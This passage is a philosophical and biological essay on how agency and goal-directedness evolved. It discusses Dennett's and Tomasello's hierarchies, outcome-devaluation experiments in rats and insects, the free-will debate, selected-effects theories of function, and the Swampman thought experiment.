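*E. coli* cells that cannot digest galactose keep swimming towards it all their lives, because they inherit the preference and only selection over many generations can change it. A person who finds that a certain cheese makes them ill can revise their goal within hours and stop going to the kitchen for it. But the nerve tissue that makes this possible uses a lot of energy, and learning takes time and involves mistakes. Selection would favour such tissue only where its benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

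### When flexibility pays

Suppose that a lizard eats insects, which gather in the open on cool days and under leaves on hot ones. It catches 10 if it searches the right place and 2 if it searches the wrong one. If 60% of days are cool, a lizard that always searches in the open averages

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

and one that always searches under leaves averages 5.2. A third lizard checks the temperature first. It judges correctly on 90% of days, and the checking costs it the equivalent of one insect a day, so it averages

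0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = 8.2

The flexible lizard does best here but would not do best everywhere. If p is the share of cool days and q is the chance of judging correctly, checking beats always searching in the open only when 8(q − p) is greater than 1. With q at 0.9, always searching in the open does better when more than 77.5% of days are cool. It also does better when the clues are poor. If the flexible lizard judged correctly on only 70% of days, it would average 6.6.

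How quickly conditions change also matters. If hot and cool periods each lasted many thousands of generations, selection could replace one fixed rule with the other. Most lizards would then have the right rule most of the time, without the effort of checking. When conditions change every day, or every few generations, neither fixed rule stays right long enough to replace the other.

Fixed rules do especially badly when conditions change between generations, because growth rates multiply from one generation to the next. Suppose that each whole generation faces either heat or cold, and that offspring are proportional to insects caught. Over the long run, a lineage that always searches in the open then grows as if it caught 10^0.6 × 2^0.4 ≈ 5.3 insects per day, rather than its average of 6.8. A flexible population still averages 8.2 in every generation.

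The flexible lizard still decides very little, because it inherits the rule "if it is hot, look under leaves". Selection can build in such a rule only if the same few conditions keep recurring. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, calls such a design a wager that the environment will be as the design needs it to be. Beavers, for example, hate the sound of running water and try to stop it, which normally leads them to repair their dams. But when a researcher played recordings of the sound, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

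Real situations also differ in many ways at once. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations, and no lineage will have met most of them often enough to evolve a rule for each. The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2024) gives the example of squirrels hiding nuts in *Die Evolution des Handelns*, the German edition of *The Evolution of Agency*. Evolution has disposed squirrels to hide nuts, but it cannot have prepared them for every place and moment, so each squirrel has to assess the situation and choose a spot. Tomasello hypothesises that where a species' surroundings are too unpredictable for fixed responses, selection favours animals that inherit goals and work out for themselves how to achieve them.

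On this view, complicated behaviour is a poor guide to agency. A spider's web is more intricate than most things a mammal makes, but Tomasello thinks the spider has little individual control over how it builds one. The lizard calculation supports the logic of his hypothesis, but it is not evidence that the surroundings of early vertebrates or mammals varied in the required way.

### Dennett's four creatures

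The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the growth of flexibility as a tower with four floors. Every floor involves generating options and testing them, but where the testing happens varies between floors.

*Darwinian* creatures behave as their genes dispose them to. Those that inherit a reluctance to step on ice drown less often than those that don't, so the reluctance spreads over generations without any individual learning it.

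*Skinnerian* creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that turn out well. Their standard of success still comes from selection, because they inherit the tendency to find food pleasant and icy water unpleasant. A Skinnerian animal that falls through the ice will avoid it in future, if it survives the first fall.

*Popperian* creatures test an action in their heads before they risk it. An animal that expects ice to crack, for example, doesn't step on it. In the philosopher Karl Popper's words, this lets our hypotheses "die in our stead". It requires what Dennett calls an inner environment, with enough information about the world that the actions that pass the test would mostly work in reality.

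*Gregorian* creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, especially words. A person who reads a warning sign by the river learns from accidents that happened to strangers.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, compared this order with what biologists know about real animals. He added a Humean creature, named after David Hume, below the Skinnerian one. It learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. Researchers have found this kind of learning in most groups of animals with a left and a right side, including in a nematode worm with 302 neurons. They have found learning from the consequences of one's actions in fewer groups, including bees, crabs and crickets, and every group that has it also has the simpler kind. This pattern might change, because some animals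 may have failed only because the test didn't suit them.

A Humean creature can learn a great deal and still have no reason to act on its surroundings. If pressing a lever brings food, the creature can learn to expect food whenever the lever happens to go down, but this expectation won't lead it to press the lever. To repeat an accidental press, an animal has to register that its own movement led to something good.

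Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett's tower probably branches above the Skinnerian floor. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two shapes apply the rule to new pairs of shapes. New Caledonian crows failed a test of causal understanding that two-year-old children passed. The task was like seeing the wind shake fruit from a branch and realising that one could shake the branch oneself. The crows only repeated actions that had already brought them food. An animal can therefore be good at abstraction without being good at understanding causes, or the reverse. Learning from others is also much more widespread than its place at the top of the tower suggests.

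Godfrey-Smith also thinks Dennett has sometimes made it too easy to be Popperian. Dennett counted fish as Popperian because they use information about their surroundings to narrow down what they try, but simple association can do that. A Popperian creature must be able to assess internally what an action would lead to. Godfrey-Smith is unsure whether any animals besides humans qualify, though he mentions some mammals and birds as possibilities.

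### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

Tomasello's sequence is about control. His agents are feedback systems, like the bacterium, but they also have a psychology that lets the individual choose among ways of reaching a goal and monitor its progress. He assigns each new kind of agency to a group of human ancestors and uses living animals as models of those ancestors.

In Tomasello's account, early vertebrates were *goal-directed* agents. He thinks they pursued a goal and adjusted as they went, as a lizard does when an insect moves. Early mammals were *intentional* agents, with a second level of control that let them plan an action, hold it back or change strategy. A squirrel, for example, can stop before a jump and take another route. Early apes were *rational* agents, which could compare possible actions and monitor their own decision-making. In support of this, *Social cognition and metacognition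 in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews experiments in which unsure apes gathered more information before choosing.

Early humans added shared agency, in which two or more individuals pursue a joint goal. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* describes shared agency as feedback control between people as well as within each person. For example, when two people carry a table, each slows down if the other stumbles, and either may complain if the other lets go.

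Dennett's and Tomasello's categories do not line up neatly, as a rough placing of some familiar organisms suggests.

| | Dennett | Tomasello |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | Darwinian | Not a psychological agent |
| Honey bee | Skinnerian | Makes a few tightly limited decisions |
| Lizard | Skinnerian | Goal-directed |
| Rat | Skinnerian, perhaps partly Popperian | Intentional |
| Chimpanzee | Perhaps Popperian | Rational |
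| Human | Gregorian | Shared |

Tomasello attributes hardly any agency to bees, although they learn from the results of their actions and can handle abstract rules. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) objects that he has no good reason to start his stages with reptiles, since many fish and some invertebrates also have sophisticated behaviour. The stages are more useful as a list of abilities than as a timeline of evolution. Experiments can sometimes settle whether a particular animal has one of these abilities.

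### Is the rat pressing for the food?

When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food, it presses again. It may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing brings it. Or past rewards may have strengthened the movement itself, so that the sight of the lever now triggers it. The rat would behave the same way in either case as long as the food stays attractive.

To separate them, psychologists use an outcome-devaluation test. They make the food unattractive while the lever is out of reach, then bring back the lever but deliver no more food, so that the rat can't learn from new presses that pressing now has a bad result. If the rat presses less than before, it must be using what it knows about the outcome.

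Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the effect in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind free. The experimenters then paired one kind with illness by injecting the rats with lithium chloride after they ate it. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had become averse to the pellets they used to earn pressed less than those averse to the free ones.

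The rats had been rewarded for pressing the lever and had never felt ill as a result, so an animal that only repeated what had worked would have kept pressing. The rats must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the pellets. This takes them beyond Dennett's Skinnerian floor, though they need not have imagined and compared several courses of action. A link from the lever to a memory of the pellet, and from that memory to nausea, would be enough.

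Adams found in 1982 that the effect depended on how much the rats had practiced. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after the pellets became disgusting to them, but for rats that had earned 500, pressing had become a habit, and they pressed about as much as before.

*Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) links the two kinds of control to different parts of the brain. Normal rats became insensitive to the food's value after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area, at the front of the brain, were insensitive even after short training. Rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area stayed sensitive even after long training. Long training therefore seems to leave the goal-directed system intact but allow another system to override it.

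The rat faces the same trade-off as the lizard. Keeping track of what an action is for takes effort, and after 500 presses with the same result, the rat has little reason to expect anything else. A fixed response becomes the better option, but here the animal's own experience fixes it, without any change in its genes. The shift also means that goal-directedness belongs to a particular action at a particular time, not to the rat as a whole.

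Mice can show both kinds of control. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), mice learned to press for rewards, and the researchers then devalued one of them with lithium chloride. Over five more days of training, mice with little previous practice pressed less and less for the devalued reward compared with the other. Mice with a lot of practice kept pressing regardless of the reward's value, even though they licked the devalued one less, a sign that they no longer wanted it much.

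Long practice does not always produce a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) points out that many studies found none even after extensive training, including a classic one in which rats performed two different actions for two different foods. The evidence that practice produces habits is even weaker in humans. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in the laboratory. In the three experiments of *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), people practised pressing a key for three days, and then the experimenters changed the task so that pressing made a reward less likely. The practised group cut back as much as a group with less training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, add that some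 apparent habits may not be habits. If the experimenters have not made an outcome unattractive enough, a person who keeps responding may still want it.

Researchers had trouble producing habits in the human experiments, but this does not cast doubt on goal-directed action itself. The evidence in insects is suggestive but less direct. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (2021) describes crickets that went without water for three days and were then given an odour together with water four times. The next day, the researchers let them drink their fill, and they no longer preferred the odour. After longer training, crickets still preferred the odour even when they had drunk their fill. Honey bees also respond less to an odour that signals sugar once the sugar has been paired with bitter quinine.

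A cricket's response can depend on what outcome it expects and whether it currently wants that outcome, and this dependence can disappear with training, as it does in rats. But the cricket has learned only that an odour predicts water, not that its own actions bring water, so the experiment cannot show that it acts in order to get a drink.

### Reasons and noise

Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, traces the evolution of agency up to human free will in *Free Agents* (2023). In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, he defines agency as an entity's capacity to act in the world for its own reasons, and he thinks all living things have it to some degree.

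According to Mitchell, the earliest cells already connected what they sensed to what was good or bad for them. In animals, layers of neurons came between sensing and moving, so a signal could inform an animal without immediately triggering a response. Some brains then became able to represent things that were not present, consider possible actions and weigh them against longer-term goals. At that point, Mitchell argues, an animal acts because of what its brain activity means to it. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a thesis Mitchell supervised, Potter (2025) makes the same case and holds that the exact chemical details matter much less than the meaning they carry at the time.

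Mitchell also argues that noise can be useful. Neurons are unreliable, so the same input does not always produce the same output. A brain can reduce this noise by pooling signals, since averaging over 100 cells with independent errors cuts the typical error to a tenth. But it can also let noise through when that helps, for example to choose between equally good options, to explore, or to be less predictable to a predator.

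Noise and control might work together, as in a hypothetical hare that knows six ways to escape from a fox. Noise in its brain calls up three of them at random, and the hare takes the best of the three. It will take the best route overall 50% of the time, the second best 30%, the third best 15%, the fourth best 5%, and the two worst never. The fox cannot predict the hare's route, yet the route still depends on how good the hare judges each one to be. Mitchell thinks that human decisions can work in a similar way, with noise influencing which ideas come to mind and the person's own reasons deciding among them. This two-stage idea of free will goes back to the psychologist William James.

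### Sapolsky's objection

Robert Sapolsky, a neurobiologist at Stanford University, argues in *Determined* (2023) that nobody has free will. To explain an action, he looks at the brain activity a second before, that morning's hormones, the person's adolescence and childhood, their genes, and the culture their ancestors built. Each of these had earlier causes, and the person controlled none of them. Sapolsky also argues that randomness could not give us free will. Random events at the smallest scale would mostly cancel out before they affected a neuron, and any that did affect one would make behaviour random rather than free.

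In the example of the hare, noise determined which three routes the hare considered, and genes and past experience determined how it ranked them. Sapolsky would say this leaves nothing for the hare itself to contribute.

Mitchell and Potter argue that modern physics does not support the view that the past fixes a single future. They also deny that randomness turns a choice into luck, because the noise does not determine the decision. Mitchell accepts that genes and upbringing shape a person's reasons, but he does not think this takes the decision away from the person. Someone with no history would have no preferences or knowledge on which to base a choice. People can also change some of their own habits over the years, and so influence what they will later want.

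The second half of this answer is stronger than the first. The hare itself ranks the routes, whatever gave it the ability, but this would also be true if its brain were fully deterministic. A computer's random-number generator usually follows a fixed rule, and a hare with something similar in its head would be just as hard for the fox to predict. Noise matters for whether the hare could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, but not for whether it was trying to escape.

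Sapolsky likewise argues against a demanding kind of freedom, the kind that would make people deserve blame or praise. His argument does not remove the difference between a rat that stops pressing a lever when the food turns bad and one that keeps pressing out of habit. Both rats are products of their genes and their past, but only the first rat's pressing depends on whether the food is worth getting.

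### Is a bacterium slightly an agent?

Mitchell thinks agency comes in degrees, so he does not draw a line between agents and everything else. Potter points out that we already judge how much control people have by degrees. A person who steals bread because they have no other way to feed their family seems to have less control over the situation than one who steals it for fun. Putting a bacterium at the bottom of the same scale is a much bigger step than comparing two people.

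The origin of flight shows why this step may achieve little. Describing the small, wingless dinosaurs that birds descended from as slightly able to fly would not help explain how birds came to fly. Biologists explain that by asking what feathers did before flight, such as keeping the animals warm, and what each later change to the arms and muscles made possible. Similarly, calling a bacterium slightly an agent does not explain how people came to deliberate. It may even hide the gap between the two, because the word "agent" suggests belief and intention, as the philosopher James DiFrisco objects in Quanta Magazine.

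In a related challenge to Dennett, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck doubted that strengthening abilities other animals already have would produce behaviour as different as ours. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, admits he had said too little about how one kind of creature could turn into the next. He still thinks evolution made these changes without giant leaps, but he allows for plateaus, where a new ability makes a large difference.

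Dennett's example of an in-between creature is a rat that falls ill once after eating something and avoids the taste from then on. Because the rat rejects the food before taking another bite, part of the testing happens inside the animal, as in a Popperian creature, though very crudely. The rat can easily be fooled, because it will avoid a harmless food if something else made it ill.

The devaluation experiments make this example more convincing than Dennett's own discussion does. Adams and Dickinson used this kind of aversion to devalue the pellets. An animal can benefit from avoiding bad food without ever having seen a lever, and from learning which actions bring food without ever having been poisoned. Neither ability is a partial form of deliberation, just as feathers that keep an animal warm are not a partial form of flight. But a rat that has both abilities and can connect them does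 something new when it holds back from an action that has never harmed it.

Bacteria have a limited place in a gradual account of this kind, which does not depend on calling them agents. They show how little a system needs in order to steer, and they may resemble an early stage of our own history. But animals evolved from other single-celled organisms, so rats did not inherit their prefrontal cortex from the swimming machinery of *E. coli* in the way that birds inherited their feathers from dinosaurs.

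The step from rats and apes to human deliberation is harder to explain. Dennett thinks that our ancestors used words before they understood what words were, much as infants babble before they can talk, and that understanding grew slowly out of the practice. Other species also pass on traditions and give alarm calls, so he has to explain why they did not develop language too. He suggests that something about our ancestors' social life favoured labels with many uses over simple signals, but he offers this only as a "maybe".

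## Does a history of selection give an organism goals?

A rat has to learn that pressing a lever brings food, but it inherits its desire for food from ancestors that ate well and left more offspring. Some philosophers think this history is part of what makes food a goal for the rat. They worked out the idea for a simpler case, the functions of body parts.

### What a heart is for

The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but nobody thinks hearts exist in order to thump. In 1973 Larry Wright, who came up with the plankton example, suggested that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later tied this idea to natural selection. In their selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the organism's ancestors.

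Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, cites a recent version that adds one condition to the usual three for natural selection: the effect itself must have helped the trait's bearers to reproduce. Only this added condition rules out the heart's sound. The sound meets the usual three because animals with thumping hearts left more offspring, but they did so because those hearts also pumped blood.

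The theory shows how an effect can help explain its own cause. Justin Garson, a philosopher who defends the theory, uses the example of zebra stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. There are striped zebras now partly because deterring flies helped their striped ancestors leave more offspring, not because of the flies that zebras deter today. This explanation applies to zebras in general. Garson doubts that selection explains why any particular zebra has stripes, which depends on its genes and development.

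The selected-effects theory also allows for malfunction. A heart in cardiac arrest pumps nothing, yet pumping is still its function, which is why doctors say that something has gone wrong with it. If functions depended only on what a part can do now, the heart would have lost its function when it stopped. The theory avoids this result by basing function on past selection rather than present ability. Many versions count only fairly recent selection, since otherwise an ostrich's wings would still be for flying and every healthy ostrich would have defective wings.

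### From functions to goals

Something can have a function without having a goal. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, recalls another of Wright's examples, a chair, which has a function but no goals because it cannot act. A heart pumps blood, but few biologists would say that it is trying to keep the organism alive.

The functions of an animal's parts don't by themselves give the whole animal a goal either. Selection can favour an insect that leaves many descendants without giving it the goal of having descendants, because nothing inside the insect registers how many grandchildren it will have and corrects its behaviour in response. This counts against the view that every organism has the goals of surviving and reproducing, and that its parts have functions because they serve those goals.

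A more promising approach starts from parts whose function is to steer. The receptors and tumble signal of *E. coli* presumably spread because together they changed what the whole cell did in ways that brought it to better places. An organism's goal would then be the state its steering machinery was selected to reach. Pumping blood does not qualify, but keeping blood pressure steady might, because the body speeds up or slows down the heart to achieve it. This account requires more than a history of selection, since the machinery must also adjust what it does. It also leaves open whether such a goal is the organism's own.

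### Eggs on a car

Mayflies begin life under water, so the adults have to find water to lay their eggs in. They recognise it largely by the light it reflects, which is horizontally polarised (its waves vibrate mostly from side to side). Glass, asphalt and dark car hoods can reflect the same kind of light, sometimes more strongly polarised than light from a river. Mayflies and other water insects lay eggs on these surfaces, where the eggs dry out and die.

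It is hard to tell from the insects' present behaviour alone that flying to the car instead of the river is a mistake. They reach the car from many directions and come back when the wind blows them off, so they show the plasticity and persistence that Ernest Nagel looked for in goal-directed behaviour. By that standard, the car is as much a goal as the river.

On the selected-effects theory, by contrast, the goal is water, and a mayfly that lays its eggs on a car has missed it. Laying eggs on shiny surfaces spread among mayflies because those surfaces were water and the eggs hatched there. Water would still be the goal even if nine out of ten mayflies near a car park laid their eggs on cars, because today's failures do not change what happened to the ancestors. The insect need not be defective, either. Its eyes work just as its ancestors' eyes did, but shininess is no longer a reliable sign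 of water.

However, the same history fits more than one goal. Where mayflies evolved, nearly every large surface that polarised light in this way was water. Mayflies that sought polarised light would have laid their eggs in the same places as mayflies that sought water and left the same number of offspring, so selection could not favour one over the other. If the goal is polarised light, the insect on the car has reached it and made no mistake.

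A defender of the theory can reply that only water explains why the eggs survived, since light did not keep them wet. But eggs also died in water with too little oxygen, so by the same reasoning the goal could be water in which eggs can hatch, or simply surviving young. Millikan and Neander disagree about a similar case, a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Millikan holds that the frog's brain represents food, which the frog needs, while Neander holds that it represents something small, dark and moving, which the frog's visual system responds to.

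A history of selection rules out many possible goals, such as finding cars in the case of mayflies, because no mayfly ever left more offspring by finding one. But several descriptions of the goal may still fit that history, with no further fact about the past to decide between them.

### Bedau's crystals

All these examples concern living things. In *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (1991), the philosopher Mark Bedau considered a population of the microscopic crystals that make up clay and mud, undergoing selection on a planet without life. The Futility Closet blog post *Evolution Without Life* (2022) summarises the example and suggests that the idea came from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith.

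A crystal grows by adding layers of atoms. When it is large enough it splits, and the pieces become seeds for new crystals, so crystals reproduce. They also vary, because all crystals have flaws that arise at random. Each new layer copies the arrangement of the layer below, including many of its flaws, so the pieces inherit many of the original's flaws. Some flaws affect a crystal's shape, how fast it grows or how easily it splits, and therefore how many descendants it leaves.

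Suppose a pool of mud starts with equal numbers of two kinds of crystal. One has a flaw that makes it split every ten days on average, while the other splits every twelve. If there is plenty of material, the first kind doubles about 36.5 times in a year and the second about 30.4 times. The first kind is then about 68 times as common as the second and makes up more than 98% of the crystals in the pool.

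On the selected-effects theory, the flaw now has a function, because crystals inherit it and those that had it left more descendants by splitting more easily. Yet it is hard to believe that the crystals split *in order to* multiply, or that anything on this planet happens for the sake of anything else. A crystal that never splits has not malfunctioned. Garson describes a similar example from the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner, in which a machine happens to duplicate any ball bearing that falls into a gap. Smooth bearings fall in more often and so become more common, but smoothness is not there for the sake of being copied.

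Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, finds the crystals a powerful counterexample to the claim that selection is enough for function, though he notes that John Basl and Ronald Sandler accept the claim. One could exclude the crystals by saying that only parts of living things have functions, but that doesn't explain why being alive should matter. It also depends on what counts as alive, and Nguyen points out that Bedau later defended a view of life on which crystals count as alive.

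The crystals are a bigger problem for a theory of functions than for a theory of goals, because they do not steer. If something prevents a crystal from splitting, nothing in the crystal changes to get around the obstacle. Someone who thinks goals require steering machinery shaped by selection can therefore accept that the crystals have functions and still deny that they have goals.

Goldstein and Soyer's virtual bacteria are a harder case. They had both the history of selection and the machinery, but finding the signal did not benefit the bacterium that found it. A selectionist could object that the programmers chose the standard of success, so any goal belongs to them. But the selectionist theory is supposed to make functions depend on what selection favoured, regardless of who or what set the conditions.

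### What is good for a thing?

Bedau concluded that teleology requires value as well as selection. Roughly, something has a purpose only if it does some good to someone or something. *Goal-directed systems and the good* argues for a similar view using the marble in a bowl, an example that was a problem for Nagel's account.

Nagel had tried to exclude the marble by requiring a goal-directed system to depend on at least two variables that can change independently. Bedau replies with a series of pendulums, which also return to rest after a push. If the weight hangs from a rubber band, the pendulum's length varies with the temperature, independently of gravity. If the weight is steel and there is a magnet beneath it, two independent forces pull it back to the middle. Bedau keeps adding parts until the length of the pendulum depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The pendulum still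 has no goal, so he thinks complexity cannot be what makes a system goal-directed.

Bedau then imagines the same marble and bowl inside an animal, as an organ of balance. The animal is balanced when the marble is at the bottom of the bowl. The marble rolls as it did before, but now it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. He thinks the difference is that the marble's behaviour benefits the animal.

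The example does not quite isolate the role of benefit, because the animal presumably also uses the marble's position as feedback to correct its posture. Bedau anticipates a similar worry and says that a marble in a bowl could be part of a complex solar system without acquiring a goal, but a solar system does not use the marble to correct anything. A better test would be a system that has feedback but benefits nothing, and the virtual bacteria come close.

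Bedau says that something is good for a thing when it promotes or forms part of the thing's own interests, which must not depend on what anyone else wants from the thing. Water is good for a plant, which can flourish or wither whether or not a gardener cares. The whirlpool in a draining bathtub also needs water to keep going, but Bedau thinks that nothing is good for it because it has no interests. He says that explaining this difference would require a theory of value, which he doesn't offer. Without one, his condition mostly restates the intuition that the crystals lack something.

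The value theory also cannot require every goal-directed action to be beneficial. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a car benefits nobody, but it still seems to be pursuing something. The theory could instead require that reaching the goal be good for organisms of that kind in normal conditions. But car parks may now be normal for some mayflies, and the obvious way to exclude car parks is to define normal conditions as those in which selection favoured the behaviour, so the value theory would then need the history of selection too.

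### Synapses, rocks and shared resources

Garson wants to repair the selected-effects theory without appealing to value, and to extend it. A developing brain forms more synapses, the connections between neurons, than it keeps, and some last longer than others because of what they do. Synapses do not reproduce, so under the traditional theory they acquire no new functions of their own. Under Garson's generalised theory they do, because functions can come from *differential retention* (some things lasting longer than others) as well as differential reproduction. The theory also covers trial-and-error learning. If an infant learns that a more piercing cry brings its father, and therefore keeps crying that way, the cry has acquired a function.

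This would let individuals acquire selected functions within their lifetimes, and these might conflict with inherited ones. Garson's example is the brain's reward system, which may have evolved to pursue food and sex but may acquire the function of pursuing cocaine.

The extension seems to imply that rocks can have functions. When waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach faster than the hard ones, the hard ones remain because they are hard, but resisting erosion is not what their hardness is for. Garson first answered that selection takes place in populations, whose members affect one another's chances, whereas rocks erode separately. Neander offered a pile of rocks that grind against one another as a counterexample. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, and critics responded with the examples of rocks in a rockslide or a tumbling machine.

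Garson's latest condition is that members of a population must affect one another's chances by using a shared resource in ways that make it easier or harder for others to use. Animals at a pool do this when one drinks the water that another needs, or when two of them drive off a rival species. Rocks that grind together share no resource, so they do not form a population. Garson adapted the idea from Peter Schulte, who had required competition.

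This definition excludes the rocks but apparently not the crystals. Clay crystals in the same pool draw on the same dissolved minerals, so one that grows fast leaves less for its neighbours. That counts against the definition by Garson's own standard. He thinks a definition seriously at odds with biologists' usage probably picks out the wrong thing, and he says biologists do not attribute functions of this kind to clay crystals.

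Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, had already argued against making functions depend on interaction. Suppose two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster. The faster strain becomes more common even though neither affects the other, and biologists treat this as natural selection. Garson replies that biologists use "population" in several ways, and that he chose one that does not depend on where an observer draws a boundary. Whether two wolves affect each other's access to food, for example, does not depend on where the Idaho border is.

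Bourrat would rather accept that the rocks' hardness has a function, but an uninteresting one. Like the durable droplets in the pond, hard rocks leave no copies for selection to improve. He suggests measuring how much selection has changed a trait, so that function comes in degrees and a heart's pumping has far more of it than a rock's hardness. But the crystals do multiply, and in the example above selection increased one kind from 50% to more than 98% in a year. A measure based only on such changes would imply that the crystals' splitting has a strong function.

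The definitions have these consequences:

| Does it have a function? | Traditional theory | Garson's latest version | Bourrat's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart that pumps | Yes | Yes | Yes, a strong one |
| Synapse that lasts because of what it does | Only one derived from the process that made it | Yes | Yes |
| Rock that outlasts softer rocks | No | No | Yes, a weak one |
| Crystal that splits easily | Yes | Apparently yes | Yes |

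### Minerals with functions

Babcock thinks these attempts to keep functions out of lifeless nature fail because functions have no such boundary. His example is the history of minerals. The cloud of dust and gas from which the solar system formed contained about a dozen kinds of mineral. Heat and water increased the number to about 250, which are found in meteorites, and Earth now has roughly 5,000. Some minerals persisted and grew in conditions that destroyed others. Quartz, for instance, rearranges its atoms at 573 °C and remains quartz, and Babcock counts this ability as a functional trait.

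He combines this with a theory of goals he developed with the biologist Daniel McShea. In their view, something larger and external directs every goal-directed system, as a chemical gradient directs a swimming bacterium and gravity directs a marble in a bowl. The more a thing can stray from its course and return to it, the more goal-directed it is. A falling rock is barely goal-directed, a marble slightly more so, a hurricane more still, and human behaviour ranks very high.

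The quartz example fits the selected-effects theory worse than Bedau's crystals do. Zebras would not have stripes if their ancestors had lacked them, but a piece of quartz that formed yesterday rearranges its atoms at 573 °C because of its chemistry, whatever happened to earlier quartz. Babcock mentions a related objection from the geologist Minik Rosing, who noted that identical minerals form again whenever the right conditions return. So past selection does not explain why quartz has this trait, even though one of the theory's main attractions was that it explained why traits exist.

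Babcock's position is consistent, but it gives history very little role in explaining goals. If goal-directedness means straying and returning, we can measure it without knowing anything about a system's past. The position also brings back the problem with the mayflies, which return to a car hood as persistently as to a river.

### Does a trait have to be useful first?

*Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) argues that the selected-effects theory has the order of explanation backwards. Selection could not have favoured the first heart-like tube that moved fluid around an animal's body unless the tube was already doing something useful. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe selection as a passive filter that lets some traits through and blocks others but does none of the work of pumping, growing or breeding. They also think the theory leads to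 a vicious regress, because it explains what today's hearts are for by referring to earlier hearts, whose function depends on still earlier ones, and so never reaches a heart that functions in its own right.

The selectionist answers by distinguishing being useful from having a function. The first tube was useful but had no function. Its usefulness caused selection to favour similar tubes, and these later tubes have a function. The regress therefore stops at something useful, just as the history of a family heirloom begins with an object that was not an heirloom when somebody bought it. Rama notes that, on this theory, functions are usually meant to explain why a trait persists, not how it first arose.

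García-Valdecasas and Deacon also recount the objection that William Harvey discovered what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, so he cannot have been thinking of natural selection. Garson can easily answer this, because he intends the theory to explain what functions are, as chemistry explains what water is. People could recognise water long before they knew its composition.

The answer to the regress has the awkward result that the first bacterium to tumble less in rising sugar did not have the goal of reaching sugar, although its distant descendants do when they swim in exactly the same way. Philosophers take this point further with Swampman, an imaginary man assembled by accident in a lightning strike.

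The answer also doesn't refute García-Valdecasas and Deacon's point about benefit. If "useful" just means "leading to more descendants", splitting easily was useful to the crystals. If it means something more, such as being good for the organism, that good came before selection and needs another explanation.

They suggest instead that a part's function is the work it does at each moment to keep the organism from running down, or to help it reproduce. For example, one can compare the work a mammal does to produce heat with the rate at which its body loses it. Clay crystals would not qualify, since they do no work to keep themselves from falling apart. But this account has trouble where the selected-effects theory does well. A stopped heart does no work, so it is unclear why pumping should still be its function. A mayfly on a car is working hard to reproduce, and nothing about its work at that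 moment shows that it is in the wrong place.

### What would have to be added?

A history of selection is not enough to give something goals, because hearts have such a history and have functions but no goals. Selectionists can also require steering machinery without weakening their theory, since selection built that machinery too. History then helps to explain why the mayfly on the car has failed, which its present behaviour and present work cannot explain, although it may not settle exactly what the mayfly's goal was.

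Many selectionists could also accept that the steering must belong to a living thing, if someone could say why life matters. Bedau would say it matters because living things can be better or worse off, while García-Valdecasas and Deacon would say it matters because organisms have to work to stay in existence. A selectionist could accept that either condition describes the organisms selection has produced, but could accept benefit as part of what a goal *is* only if benefit consisted only of survival and reproduction. Babcock would require neither life nor benefit.

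They would therefore disagree about whether the virtual bacteria had a goal. The bacteria did have one if having a goal only means adjusting one's behaviour to reach a state that selection favoured. If failure must also be bad for the thing that fails, the bacteria had no goal, and more selection of the same kind would not have given them one.

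## Could something have goals without a history of selection?

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. Nobody notices. But Swampman has no childhood or ancestors, and natural selection played no part in making him.

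Suppose Davidson was thirsty when the lightning struck. Swampman's brain and body are in the same state as Davidson's, so he heads for the tap, and if the tap is dry he looks in the fridge. He certainly seems to be trying to get a drink. If he is, then having a goal doesn't require a history of selection. On the selected-effects theory, though, his heart doesn't have the function of pumping, because he didn't inherit it, and nothing in his brain has the function of steering him to water. A theory that derives goals from such functions implies that he has no goals.

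The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes an older example, from 1976, in which Christopher Boorse imagined a population of rabbits coming together by accident. Boorse thought we could still say what the rabbits' parts were for. The rabbits are a cleaner test than Swampman, who seems to remember a life he never had. Davidson concluded that Swampman could not recognise anyone or mean anything by his words, because he had never met the people or things in question, whereas running from a fox depends less on having met that fox before.

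### Why some philosophers discount Swampman

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) accepts that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly. She says that if his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

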